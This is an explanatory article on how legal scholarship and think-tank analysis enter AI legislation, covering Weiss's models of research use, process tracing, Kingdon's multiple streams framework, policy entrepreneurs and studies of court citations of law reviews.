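# How Legal Scholarship and Think-Tank Analysis Enter AI Legislation

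## What it means for research to enter the law

Legal scholars, advocacy groups and think tanks (organisations outside government that produce policy analysis to influence policy) publish a great deal on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. Over the same years, legislatures, agencies and courts have begun to make binding rules on AI, some of which closely resemble what a professor or an analyst had proposed earlier. Showing that the earlier work contributed to the rule is much harder than finding a resemblance, and social scientists have studied the general problem of tracing such influence for about half a century.

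### Kinds of work and where they land

The traditional form of American legal scholarship is the law review article, a long, heavily footnoted paper in a journal that law students usually edit. It typically describes a gap in existing law and ends by proposing a rule to fill it. A policy report covers similar ground for readers with less time, mostly officials and their staff, and tends to lead with its recommendations. A model bill is statutory text written by an outside group, ready for a legislator to introduce. Outsiders can also address a decision already under way by submitting public comments on an agency's proposed rule, giving expert testimony to a committee or a court, or filing a friend-of-the-court brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit.

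In practice these categories overlap. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) is written for lawmakers but looks like scholarship. It is about fifty pages long, with footnotes throughout, and was written by a law student and a law professor and published by a think tank, the Institute for Law & AI. Other organisations produce nearly every kind of document. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms, keeps a public library of two-page summaries, briefs, comments, testimony and white papers. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) announced a recent addition, a survey of state AI bills.

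This work can enter statutes, agency rules and court opinions. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Legislators and their aides decide what it should do, and lawyers in a legislative drafting office usually write the text, sometimes starting from a draft that an outside group supplied. An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency makes under powers from a statute. The agency's own lawyers and specialists draft it, in the United States normally through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and must consider them. A court opinion is a judge's written reasons for a decision. Judges write opinions with the help of law clerks, often recent graduates who do much of the research.

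### How much AI law there is

Most new American AI statutes come from the states. State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145, up from 635 and 99 in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a public tracker from MultiState, a firm that follows bills for clients. MultiState counted fewer than 200 bills in 2023. Curl and Rozenshtein take their figures from the same tracker. For 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counts 1,539 bills and 280 new laws, according to *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026).

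Totals from different trackers aren't directly comparable because the trackers define an "AI bill" differently. MultiState includes bills on driverless cars and facial recognition, as well as study committees and budget items. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI, and counts 210 of them in 42 states for 2025. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 a year earlier.

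The counts are a small example of analysis entering a political argument. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited 1,200 state bills as a sign of fifty states going in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, used a different measure in *Patchwork or Consensus*, responding that only 26 of the bills from 2025 had become laws directly regulating AI companies.

The share of bills that become law is the important figure for tracing influence. By MultiState's count, it was about one in eight in 2025, so a bill that contains a scholar's proposal will usually expire at the end of the session.

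### Three kinds of use

Uptake is the use of research or analysis in making a law, rule or judgment, whether or not anyone credits it. The terms for different kinds of uptake go back to studies of government in the 1970s, especially those by the American sociologist Carol Weiss. She listed seven models of research use in a 1979 paper, which AcaWiki condenses in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. Later researchers mostly use three categories.

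Instrumental use means that research changes a specific decision or provision. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a federal agency to regulate consumer loans as an existing commission regulates products such as toasters. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. It changed the design, but the core of her proposal is in the statute.

Conceptual use means that research changes how lawmakers see a problem without determining any specific provision. The classic legal example is an 1890 article in which Louis Brandeis and a law partner argued that scattered rulings on letters, manuscripts and the like already protected a general right to privacy. American courts and legislatures then spent decades working out what that right covered. *Mapping AI Policy* has a similar aim on a smaller scale. Curl and Rozenshtein offer lawmakers a way to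 sort policies by the harm at issue and by the actor a law should target, from chip makers to end users, but decline to advocate particular ones.

Symbolic use means officials cite research to justify a decision they already made on other grounds. When the Supreme Court struck down school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it listed psychological studies in a footnote, and many scholars believe the justices would have ruled the same way without them.

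Weiss expected to find little instrumental use. For a study to settle a decision, she wrote, officials must face a well-defined choice that depends at least partly on information, and the findings must be clear, comprehensible, on time and not in conflict with strong political interests. These conditions are rarely all met, and she thought most studies "appear to come and go without leaving any discernible mark". The decisions that research did affect directly were usually narrow and low-level. In her view, officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Conaway, who has spent her career between research and education policy, quotes that line with approval and thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use.

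If that is right, influence is hard to measure, because the most common kind of use leaves the least evidence. A change in how people think, unlike a change to a provision, has no text or date, and a claim that research caused it is almost impossible to refute.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Judges and lawmakers may cite research that did not influence them. Weiss described agencies that used research to deflect criticism, or allied themselves with well-known researchers for the prestige. She also observed that research on social questions rarely converges, so advocates of almost any policy can find a study to support it. A judge or committee that has already reached a conclusion can do the same, and the footnote will look no different from one citing research that shaped the decision.

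Counting citations can just as easily miss research that did shape a law. Statutes have no footnotes, and an aide who copies a definition from a think-tank report has no duty to mention the source. The aide may have good reason not to if the think tank is unpopular with the other party.

Two authors may also have drawn on a common source. A professor and a legislative drafter who read the same federal guidance may arrive at the same duty in nearly the same words without knowing of each other. In AI law, the common source is very often another state's bill. The civil-liberties union and a technology centre at Brown University used computational methods to analyse 1,804 state and federal bills, and describe proposals that borrow and refine one another's language (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). The industry group CCIA makes the same observation in *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For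 example, Brennen counts 14 chatbot laws that states enacted in the first half of 2026, most of which build on two laws that California and New York passed in 2025. A scholar who recommended in 2023 that chatbots be required to disclose that they are not human could point to many of the new laws as vindication, but their drafters could have taken the requirement from the California statute without reading the scholar's work.

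The last difficulty is selection, because lawmakers look for analysts who already agree with them. Weiss thought that once a debate has split along political lines, research is unlikely to change anyone's mind and has more effect when partisans are ready to fight for it. A senator who invites a professor to testify has usually read enough to know what the professor will say. This weakens any claim that the professor changed the senator's mind. It is less of a problem for the more modest claim that a senator who already wanted a law took a particular clause from the professor. Treating these two claims as one causes a good deal of confusion about influence.

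### An invented case

Suppose that a law professor publishes an article on hiring software in the spring of 2023. She proposes that every employer who uses such software must keep a working copy of each version for forty months, so that a rejected applicant can have the decision rerun. In January 2025 a state senator introduces a bill containing that duty. The university's press office announces that her research has shaped the law. (It has shaped, at most, a bill.)

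Political scientists test a claim like this by process tracing, which checks a causal claim about a single case, step by step, against dated documents and testimony. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) frames the question as "Was X a cause of Y in case Z?" The method relies mainly on two tests. A hoop test looks for evidence that must be present if the claim is true, so failing it eliminates the claim, but passing it doesn't prove the claim. A smoking gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. Finding that evidence comes close to confirming the claim, and not finding it weakens the claim somewhat without eliminating it. Evidence that leans one way but meets neither standard is called a straw in the wind.

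The first hoop test is whether the article came before the bill. If the senator's files contain a 2021 draft that already includes the forty-month duty, the professor did not inspire it. Publication and introduction dates can mislead, since law professors circulate manuscripts months before publication and bills exist as drafts long before anyone introduces them. Here the article came first, so the claim survives, but passing adds little support. Under Mahoney's rule, passing a hoop test counts in proportion to how rare the condition is, and nearly everything written about hiring software came out before January 2025.

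Shared wording can be strong evidence of borrowing or none, depending on how unusual the words are. If an article and a bill both require "reasonable care", the match is no evidence, because lawyers have used the phrase for centuries and Colorado's AI Act of 2024 uses it too. A matching period of forty months is better evidence, because drafters working independently tend to choose two, three or five years. Such a match, particularly alongside a matching unusual definition, is hard to explain unless one text is based on the other or both are based on a third.

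Contact between author and drafter needs dates as well. An email from the autumn of 2024 in which the senator's aide pastes in two paragraphs of the article and asks the drafting office to turn them into a bill is a smoking gun. A meeting in the same months, with no record of what was discussed, is a straw in the wind. If the first contact came in March 2025, when the senator needed a witness for a hearing, it doesn't support the claim and suggests that the senator already had the bill and went looking for an expert to defend it. Failing a smoking gun test counts against a claim more heavily when the evidence is of a kind that normally exists. Finding no contact in a complete archive of an office's emails is therefore informative, but a lack of records from an office that is exempt from public-records law, as the US Congress is, means very little.

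Finally, a plausible rival origin can undo most of the support from the other evidence. Suppose that a neighbouring state considered a bill in 2024 that also specified forty months. The wording would still be evidence of copying, but the senator's aide could have copied the neighbour's bill. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) explains how passing or failing each test affects both the favoured explanation and its rivals. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepts Sherry Zaks's later refinement that rivals need not exclude each other. For example, the neighbour's drafter may have read the article, in which case both accounts are true and the professor influenced the senator's bill indirectly.

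Collier's addendum also recommends a newer version of the method that replaces the pass-or-fail tests with probabilities. It uses Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

In a calculation with made-up numbers for the hiring bill, the chance that the article was the source starts at one in five, or odds of 0.25. The order of the dates is certain if the claim is true and, say, 70 per cent likely if it is false, which raises the odds to about 0.36, a probability of 26 per cent. If the match on forty months had a 40 per cent chance of occurring when the aide worked from the article and a 4 per cent chance otherwise, it would raise the odds tenfold and the probability to 78 per cent. But once the researcher finds the neighbour's bill, the match is roughly as likely without the article as with it,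 and the probability drops back to 26 per cent. Nobody can know these inputs with any precision, but the arithmetic shows that the strength of a match in wording depends almost entirely on how well the researcher has searched for other places the words could have come from.

Few real cases are as well documented as this one, and researchers mostly work with one or two kinds of evidence at a time. Citation counts measure the use of research that judges and legislators acknowledge. Researchers can also compare dated public comments with an agency's dated replies and final text. Comparing texts by computer can detect uncredited copying, but cannot by itself establish who copied from whom. Some researchers survey lawmakers and their staff about what they use, or run field experiments in which they send research to some offices and not to others. Funding records show who paid for a piece of work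 and for the people who brought it to the legislature. Case histories trace a single law using drafts, hearings and interviews, and they come closest to the full test that the invented bill allows.

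## Two theories of how proposals become law

Scholars of lawmaking usually rely on two bodies of political science to decide which dates and documents matter in a case history. One is the multiple streams framework, John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics come together at the right moment. The other is the study of policy entrepreneurs, the people and groups who invest time, money or reputation to get a proposal adopted. Both draw on Kingdon, who described entrepreneurs as the people who join the three, but research on entrepreneurs has since become a separate field.

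### Kingdon's framework

Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted to know why officials in Washington took some subjects seriously and ignored others. According to a SuperSummary study guide, he conducted 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979 with people in and around the federal government who worked on health or transport, and added 23 case studies. His book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), distinguishes throughout between the agenda, which is the list of subjects officials are paying serious attention to, and the alternatives, which are the proposals they consider for dealing with those subjects.

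Kingdon adapted the "garbage can" model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen had published in 1972 with universities as their main example. In their account, people drop problems and solutions into an organisation more or less independently, and a decision depends on what happens to be there when someone has to choose. In passages reproduced on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, Kingdon notes that people often produce solutions out of self-interest, to keep a job or expand a unit, with no particular problem in mind. Law professors fit this description well because they need to publish, so they often have a proposal years before a legislature has a use for it.

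Kingdon reduced the model to three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to think they should act on a condition that people have long tolerated. This can happen because a statistic worsens, an existing programme produces complaints, or a focusing event such as a crash or a scandal occurs. People can define different problems from the same facts. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) give the example of tobacco, which governments have seen over five decades as a source of jobs and tax revenue, a harmful but legal product, a product in need of regulation, and part of an epidemic.

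In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. Kingdon's specialists include academics, congressional staff, interest-group analysts, and officials in budget and planning offices. They try ideas on one another over lunch, in articles, at hearings, and in bills that nobody expects to pass. He called this "softening up" and found that it often took years. He compared the process to natural selection in a primeval soup, where most new proposals recombine old ones. On this view, a bill that dies at the end of a session is not necessarily wasted effort.

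The politics stream consists of the national mood, election results, personnel changes and pressure-group campaigns. It shifts on its own schedule, and specialists have little control over it.

A policy window is a short period in which advocates can move a proposal onto the agenda or into law. It opens when the problem stream or the politics stream changes. Some windows are predictable, as when a programme comes up for renewal, while others follow an accident or an election. They close when officials feel they have dealt with the matter, when attention moves on, or when nobody has a workable proposal. A window may close before anyone can write a sound proposal from scratch, so finished proposals have a large advantage.

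One of Kingdon's main cases is the health maintenance organisation. By 1970 the cost of the federal health programmes was rising fast, and the Nixon administration wanted a health policy of its own. Paul Ellwood, a physician who ran a policy research group in Minneapolis, met senior health officials that winter and proposed prepaid group practice, in which patients pay a fixed fee in advance for their care. Such plans had existed for decades, but Ellwood gave them a new name and argued that they would restrain costs through competition. Nixon endorsed the idea in 1971, and Congress passed a law in 1973. Kingdon contrasts this with the failure of national health insurance under President Carter. Detailed proposals for it had also been ready for years, but the budget and the politics were unfavourable.

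Success in one policy area can also open a window in a related one, which Kingdon called spillover. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, then trucking and the railways in 1980.

### Which proposals survive, and what academics contribute

Most ideas in the policy stream disappear. Kingdon thought the survivors passed three kinds of test. The first is technical feasibility, meaning that specialists can see how the proposal would work in practice. Someone who wants a state to inspect the training data of every large AI model, for example, has to say which agency would do it, with what staff and powers. The second is whether the proposal fits the prevailing values of the specialists and, more loosely, of the public. The third is whether specialists expect the budget to bear the cost, the public to go along, and elected officials to be receptive. This last test makes the policy and political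 streams overlap, because specialists trim proposals to suit the politics before politicians see them.

Kingdon divided the participants into a visible cluster, which includes the president, prominent members of Congress, the parties and the press, and a hidden cluster of specialists, including academics. The visible cluster has more influence on the government's agenda, while the hidden cluster has more influence on the policy alternatives it considers. Airline deregulation fits this model well. Economists had argued for years that federal control of fares and routes kept prices high, but Congress acted only after politicians wanted a way to address inflation and overregulation.

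However, his figures show only modest influence for academics. *Does Anyone Listen to U.S. Academics?* (Goss, 2017) reports that academics, researchers and consultants ranked fourth as a source of new policy ideas, behind the president, Congress and interest groups. Only 15 per cent of the interviewees rated academics as very important, and academics had that standing in only a sixth of the 23 case studies. The figures come from two fields of federal policy before Washington's think tanks multiplied in the 1980s, so they are a poor guide to how much academics influence state AI bills today. His finding that different groups set the agenda and develop the alternatives is more durable, and it can be checked against a case history.

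### From the agenda to the final vote, and to Brussels

Kingdon explained how subjects reach the agenda in a country with weak parties and separate branches of government. Nikolaos Zahariadis, who studied privatisation in Britain and France in the 1990s, extended Kingdon's framework to cover the final decision. He also simplified the politics stream, treating the governing party's ideology as the main factor, because party leaders in those countries can usually deliver their members' votes.

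Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer extended the framework by splitting the process into an agenda window, when an issue can get serious attention, and a decision window, when a particular text can be adopted. Each window requires its own coupling, the framework's term for joining the streams. Agenda-coupling attaches a proposal to a problem. Decision-coupling means finding a majority for specific wording, which usually requires concessions and package deals. Ministers or party leaders tend to do this, and later authors call them political entrepreneurs to distinguish them from the advocates who developed the proposal.

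Separating agenda setting from adoption helps in tracing research, since a professor's clause can be in the bill that reaches the agenda but be dropped during bargaining over the final text. The distinction also covers the many proposals that governments take up but never adopt, which Signé (2026) still treats as a central puzzle in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*.

The multiple streams theory needed more adjustment to fit the European Union, and *Ambiguity, multiple streams, and EU policy*, by Ackrill, Kay and Zahariadis, reviews the attempts. Nicole Herweg's version, summarised in van den Bergh's *Dissecting the primeval policy soup* (2023), is among the most complete. An advocate in Brussels has to show that a national problem justifies European action. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a strong position in the problem stream because it produces many of the indicators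 and benchmarking reports. Advocates can find ready proposals more easily than in a single country because they can pick one that a member state has already tried. Herweg dropped the national mood from the theory, arguing that Europe has no single public whose mood anyone could measure.

It is less clear how much room this leaves for outsiders. *Explaining transformative change in EU climate policy* uses policy documents and 15 interviews to compare the European Green Deal, the climate programme of 2019, with the years of stagnation after the financial crisis and the failed Copenhagen summit. International events could open a window for policy change, but success also depended on a motivated entrepreneur with formal authority. This was most often the Commission, which selects, rejects or reshapes the ideas that specialists offer. Because the two periods differed so much economically, comparing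 them can't isolate the effect of one actor. Still, the comparison suggests that a European academic with a good proposal needs an insider to adopt it. Researchers have since applied the framework to the EU AI Act.

### Policy entrepreneurs

Kingdon defined policy entrepreneurs as advocates who invest "time, energy, reputation, money" in a position in return for some future gain. The gain can be material, or it can be the satisfaction of advancing a cause or simply taking part. He found such people inside and outside government. The successful ones had some claim to a hearing, good political connections and, above all, persistence. Kingdon had individuals in mind. *Comparing Strategies and Success of Policy Entrepreneurs in EU Energy and Climate* (von Malmborg, 2024) reports that European researchers now include organisations, so a think tank or even the Commission can qualify.

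The best-known statistical test is Michael Mintrom's *Policy Entrepreneurs and the Diffusion of Innovation* (1997). It concerns school choice, policies that let parents pick a school other than the one their address assigns them. Mintrom surveyed education-policy experts across the 48 contiguous American states to find out where entrepreneurs had promoted the idea and what they had done. He then used event history analysis, which estimates the chance, year by year, that a state that has not yet acted will do so. After accounting for other influences on state legislatures, he found that the presence and actions of entrepreneurs significantly raised the chances that a legislature would consider school choice and that it would approve it.

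The design is much stronger than a set of success stories because it includes states where nothing passed. But experts may remember successful advocates better, and entrepreneurs may focus on states that were already leaning toward their proposals. Either would make entrepreneurs look more effective than they are. Only experiments that randomly assign which legislators receive the material remove the second problem entirely.

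Other work focuses on what entrepreneurs do. Von Malmborg cites a 2020 literature review that counted 20 strategies. Four matter most for tracing research into law. Framing means presenting a condition as a problem that the entrepreneur's proposal would solve. Coalition building brings in insiders, such as officials and committee staff, along with allies outside government. Drafting turns an idea into text that a legislator can introduce. Von Malmborg regards such work on the technical and legal side of a solution as one thing that separates entrepreneurs from ordinary lobbyists. Demonstration means getting a scheme running somewhere and pointing to it as an example. School-choice advocates in other states could cite Minnesota, which began letting pupils enrol across district lines in the late 1980s. Entrepreneurs also shop for venues, taking a proposal that one committee or level of government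 has refused to another that may accept it.

Von Malmborg compared such strategies in four areas of EU energy and climate law between 2011 and 2023: buildings, companies, shipping, and the principle of putting energy efficiency first. Public, private and civic entrepreneurs used broadly similar methods, though civic groups built wider coalitions, and none of the three groups was clearly more successful. Entrepreneurs who wanted change were more active than those defending the status quo, and von Malmborg concludes that this made them more successful. That conclusion is weaker than it looks because all four processes ended in new or amended legislation, so defenders of the status quo were bound to appear less successful.

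### Objections and replies

Critics complain most often that the framework can fit any successful proposal. Once a law has passed, a researcher can nearly always find an event that preceded it, a document that anticipated it and a politician who supported it. Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn in *Kingdon à la Carte* that mistaking a metaphor for a model makes testable theory harder to develop. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard chapters on the framework, but only 334 of them stated in the abstract that they applied, tested or examined it. An earlier review of more than 300 studies found that authors used the same terms without agreed definitions.

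Defenders have replied with explicit hypotheses. The central one, as worded in *From policy theory to application* by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, is that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready for coupling and an entrepreneur promotes the change. This is an improvement, but because the hypothesis only says "more likely", no single case can refute it. Testing it requires comparing successful proposals with ones that had the same advantages and failed. The researcher also has to judge whether the streams were ready without knowing the outcome, which hardly anyone studying a famous law can do.

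Another objection is that the streams aren't independent. Specialists define problems to suit the solutions they have, and politicians commission the reports they later cite. A single foundation can pay for the study that identifies a harm, the model bill that addresses it and the campaign that makes legislators care. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer accept much of this and now describe the streams as interdependent, each with its own dynamics but able to set off changes in the others. The concession is sensible, but if advocates can produce the event that opens the window, the window explains less of their success, and the researcher has to ask who produced the event.

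Researchers also tend to identify policy entrepreneurs by their success, so equally persistent advocates whose bills die usually go unrecorded. Mintrom partly addressed this problem by looking for entrepreneurs in every state his survey covered. The more general remedy is to study failures, as Elin Lerum Boasson and Dave Huitema urged in 2017, but von Malmborg says few researchers have done so. Boasson and Huitema also exclude powerful people who are merely doing their jobs with the usual tools, so that the term doesn't cover every committee chair who has passed a bill.

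### Three rival explanations

Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework (1988) covers policy change over a decade or more. Legislators, officials, researchers, journalists and interest groups who share basic beliefs about a policy area work together against a coalition with different beliefs. Their core beliefs hardly change, and they learn from research mostly about secondary matters, such as how to design a rule. Major policy change tends to follow an outside shock or a change in which coalition holds power. Each side also tends to see the other as more wicked and more powerful than it is, which Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith called the devil shift. Sabatier expects the same people to be on the same sides before and after a policy window, whereas Kingdon expects participants to drift in and out. The theories may be compatible. In *Moving Policy Theory Forward* (2016), Howlett, McConnell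 and Perl propose extending Kingdon's framework beyond the agenda stage so that researchers can combine the two.

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff observed that American lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if lobbying worked by persuasion. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), they argue that legislators have more goals than they have time to pursue, and that outsiders give their allies a "legislative subsidy" of free expertise, drafting and information. Suppose a senator's aide can spare 30 hours for an AI bill that would take 80 to prepare. A group that supplies draft text and a memo on other states' laws might cut the work to 25 hours, so the bill goes ahead without anyone changing their mind. The same help would be useless to an opponent, who wouldn't have spent any time on the bill anyway. This account doesn't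 require a policy window, and it fits what Weiss observed about research in partisan disputes.

Peter Haas gave experts a larger role. In 1992 he defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Governments turn to these experts when they are unsure what to do, and the experts' influence lasts when they take up official posts. Haas's best-known case is pollution control in the Mediterranean, where governments that gave marine scientists a role became stronger supporters of a joint clean-up plan. The theory depends on experts agreeing. AI specialists disagree about which harms the law should address first, so Haas's account probably applies only to narrow technical questions, if at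 all.

### Predictions that could fail

The following predictions come mostly from Kingdon, with some help from his rivals. Each is specific enough for a case history to contradict.

1. Specialists circulated the adopted provision before the window opened. A central provision with no trace in any article, report or earlier bill, which staff or negotiators wrote in the weeks after the event, would count against this. Only a match on specifics counts, as with the forty months in the invented hiring bill.

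2. An event or a change in politics opened the window. It would count against this if the bill advanced through ordinary committee work with no such change, or if similar events elsewhere left the agenda untouched. Lawmakers' statements from the time are better evidence than interviews after the law has become famous.

3. An entrepreneur was promoting the proposal before the window opened and reached the sponsors before they introduced the bill. First contact after introduction would count against this, as it did for the professor in the invented case. So would finding equally energetic advocates who took the same proposal to comparable legislatures under similar conditions and got nowhere.

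4. Research affects what a law contains more than whether the legislature acts. The finding to look for is a legislature that took up a subject because of an article or report, before any public event or political pressure. Recorded opponents who changed their votes after reading an analysis would be harder still to explain, and would count against Hall and Deardorff as well.

5. The same research fails when politics turn. If a governor, a majority or an administration changes while the proposal, the evidence and the advocates stay the same, the proposal's fortunes should change too. A bill that passes in much the same form under a hostile government would count against this. One that passes only after its advocates have rewritten it would not, and a comparison of the two versions would show which parts the new politics ruled out.

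## Citations of legal scholarship in court opinions

Court opinions, unlike statutes, cite their sources, so researchers can count how often judges cite legal scholarship over decades and across hundreds of thousands of opinions. Most studies of these citations count only articles in law reviews and similar journals, not books. Courts must follow statutes and the rulings of higher courts, but articles aren't binding, so judges choose whether to cite them.

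### The Supreme Court since 2005

Burnworth (2026), in *The U.S. Supreme Court's Increasing Use of Legal Scholarship*, searched the justices' signed opinions from September 2005 through the 2023 term (October 2023 to summer 2024) for law journal abbreviations. The justices cited scholarship 13 times in the 2008 term, 176 times in 2017 and 199 times in 2022, although they were deciding fewer cases. The share of opinions citing at least one article rose from 5 per cent in the 2008 term to a peak of 33.3 per cent in 2020, and averaged 17.3 per cent.

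Burnworth gives 1,498 as the number of opinions that cite scholarship, but this must be the number of citations. On average, 17.3 per cent of the 3,002 opinions in the dataset cite scholarship, which is about 520 opinions, and only 388 cases cite any. The reported average of 75 citations a term over 19 terms comes to roughly 1,400 citations, which is much closer to 1,498.

Brent Newton, who teaches law at Penn State, and his student May Hennessy did a separate count of the articles cited in 1,441 opinions from October 2013 to June 2024. *An unexpected shift to the right* (Newton, 2025) reports that 34.0 per cent of these opinions cite at least one article, compared with 20.2 per cent in Newton's earlier study of 2001 to 2011. The average number of articles cited per opinion rose from 0.52 to 1.0.

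Both studies found that citation has increased, but their estimates of the increase differ. Newton's earlier average, applied to the 1,961 opinions he examined, implies about 93 citations a year. Burnworth found 13 in the 2008 term and similarly low numbers in the surrounding years. The two counts are much closer for recent terms. Burnworth's search probably missed many early citations, so the Court's use of scholarship has more likely doubled than grown fifteenfold.

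Conservative justices account for most of the increase. By Newton's count, they made 72.5 per cent of the citations between 2013 and 2024. They outnumbered the liberals, but that doesn't explain why individual justices cited scholarship more often. Clarence Thomas cited an article in 13.3 per cent of his opinions in the earlier period and 43.9 per cent in the later one. Newton guesses that conservatives cite more scholarship because more of their former clerks have become law professors and because justices who want to overrule precedent need other support. Burnworth points out that the first big jump, in the 2017 term, followed the arrival of Neil Gorsuch, who cites scholarship in a larger share of his opinions than any other justice in that dataset.

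A few authors and journals receive a large share of the citations. The *Harvard Law Review* and the *Yale Law Journal* together supply about a fifth of Burnworth's citations. The justices cited 921 law professors, 631 of them only once and 14 of them more than ten times. Twelve of the thirteen most cited have ties to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. That label is rough, because Burnworth applied it to anyone who had spoken at two or more of the society's events and then removed three professors by hand. Prominent constitutional scholars get many such invitations, and some go to argue with their hosts. However, in his first study, *Law Review Scholarship in the Eyes of the Twenty-First Century Supreme Court* (2012), Newton found that the justices drew on journals of every rank and that many of the articles were by authors other than full-time law professors.

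*Trump v. CASA* (2025) concerned whether one federal trial judge may block a government policy across the whole country. In her majority opinion, Amy Coney Barrett wrote that such orders had no long history, and she cited Samuel Bray, a law professor at Chicago, eleven times across four articles. Burnworth also finds heavy citation of scholarship in the Court's rulings on guns and on race in college admissions. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, cites the most scholarship of all.

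### The federal appeals courts

The federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, decide far more cases than it does. In *The Use of Legal Scholarship by the Federal Courts of Appeals*, Schwartz and Petherbridge (2011) ran an automated search on 296,098 of these courts' reported opinions from 1950 to 2008. Of these, 22,479 (7.6 per cent) cited at least one journal article. The share rose until the late 1970s or early 1980s, fell for seven or eight years, and stayed level from about 1990. In the last decade of the study, it was still more than two and a half times as high as in the 1950s.

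Schwartz and Petherbridge also tested which factors correlated with citation from 1990 to 2008. Courts cited less scholarship when they had more opinions to write per judge or more criminal appeals, and more when they had more constitutional cases. More conservative courts also cited less, which Schwartz and Petherbridge tentatively attribute to the politics of law professors or to a conservative preference for formal legal sources. The recent reversal at the Supreme Court makes the second explanation harder to believe.

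About 14 per cent of the judges made half of the citations in those years. The median judge made 13, while the top three made 528, 355 and 346. Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, both former academics, were among the judges who cited scholarship most. A professor cited by one of these judges has reached someone who reads law reviews, which the average appeals judge does not.

### Why older studies found a decline

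Until about 2010, most researchers believed that courts were abandoning law reviews as a source. McClintock (1998), in *The Declining Use of Legal Scholarship by Courts*, counted citations of forty leading journals by federal courts and state supreme courts in 1975–76, 1985–86 and 1995–96, and reported a fall of 47.35 per cent over the two decades. Pierce and Reuben (2010), in *The Law Review Is Dead; Long Live the Law Review*, noticed that the fall in his totals, from 7,131 to 4,018, is 43.65 per cent.

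Pierce and Reuben's larger objection was to McClintock's list of forty journals. Law schools started 137 specialised journals in the first eight years of the 1990s, compared with 27 in the whole of the 1960s, so judges could cite as much scholarship as before while citing the listed journals less. When Pierce and Reuben extended McClintock's method to 2005–06, they found that citations had fallen by about 60 per cent in twenty years. When they searched for any law review or law journal instead, the share of Supreme Court cases citing one rose from 12.9 per cent in 1960–64 to 31.4 per cent in 2005–09. In state supreme courts, citations to the listed journals fell by 61 per cent, but the share rose in the broader search.

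Both of these results have problems. The search based on the old list found no Supreme Court citations of the *Harvard Law Review* in 2005–06 and only two in the appeals courts, down from 104 a decade earlier, almost certainly because the search failed. The broader search probably missed older citations. Schwartz and Petherbridge discovered that Westlaw, the legal database all of them used, removes the spaces from some citations, mostly in opinions from before about 1997, so a search for "L. Rev." misses "Harv.L.Rev." When they rebuilt their own search with the journals' names, an apparent rise over the last twenty years of their study disappeared. In Pierce and Reuben's figures for the early 1960s, cases citing only a "law journal" outnumber those citing only a "law review" by 39 to 26. By the late 1990s, cases citing only a "law review" were ahead by 75 to 20. Most leading journals are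 law reviews, so the early figures look too low and the rise too steep.

For *The Citing of Law Reviews by the Supreme Court* (2000), Sirico and his assistants read the Court's opinions in print and counted citations to every legal periodical. Citations fell by 72 per cent, from 963 in the 1971–73 terms to 271 in 1996–98. This was partly because the number of opinions fell by almost half, but citations per opinion still fell by 45 per cent.

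Sirico's figures can be set beside Newton's, because both report citations per opinion.

| Supreme Court opinions from | Law review citations per opinion | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–73 terms | 0.86 | Sirico |
| 1981–83 terms | 0.68 | Sirico |
| 1991–93 terms | 0.75 | Sirico |
| 1996–98 terms | 0.47 | Sirico |
| 2001–2011 | 0.52 | Newton |
| 2013–2024 | 1.0 | Newton |

The Supreme Court's use of scholarship seems to have fallen from the 1970s to the late 1990s, stayed low for about a decade, and then risen above its old level. The appeals courts showed a different pattern, at least until 2008. People can therefore find support for claiming that courts have stopped reading law reviews or that they read them more than ever, depending on which court and period they choose.

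### What a citation shows

Chief Justice John Roberts joked in 2011 that any law review would contain something like "the influence of Immanuel Kant on evidentiary approaches in 18th-century Bulgaria". Dennis Jacobs, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in New York, said in 2007 that he hadn't opened a law review in years. Harry Edwards, an appeals judge in Washington, complained in 1992 that professors wrote too much abstract theory to be helpful. But he also wrote that he used scholarship without citing it, and that citation studies "invariably underestimate utility".

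Schwartz and Petherbridge answered Roberts with a second study, *An Empirical Assessment of the Supreme Court's Use of Legal Scholarship*, which covers 61 years of the Court's decisions. They report that the Court uses scholarship disproportionately in cases that are more important or harder to decide. They regard this as strong evidence against the claim that judges find scholarship useless.

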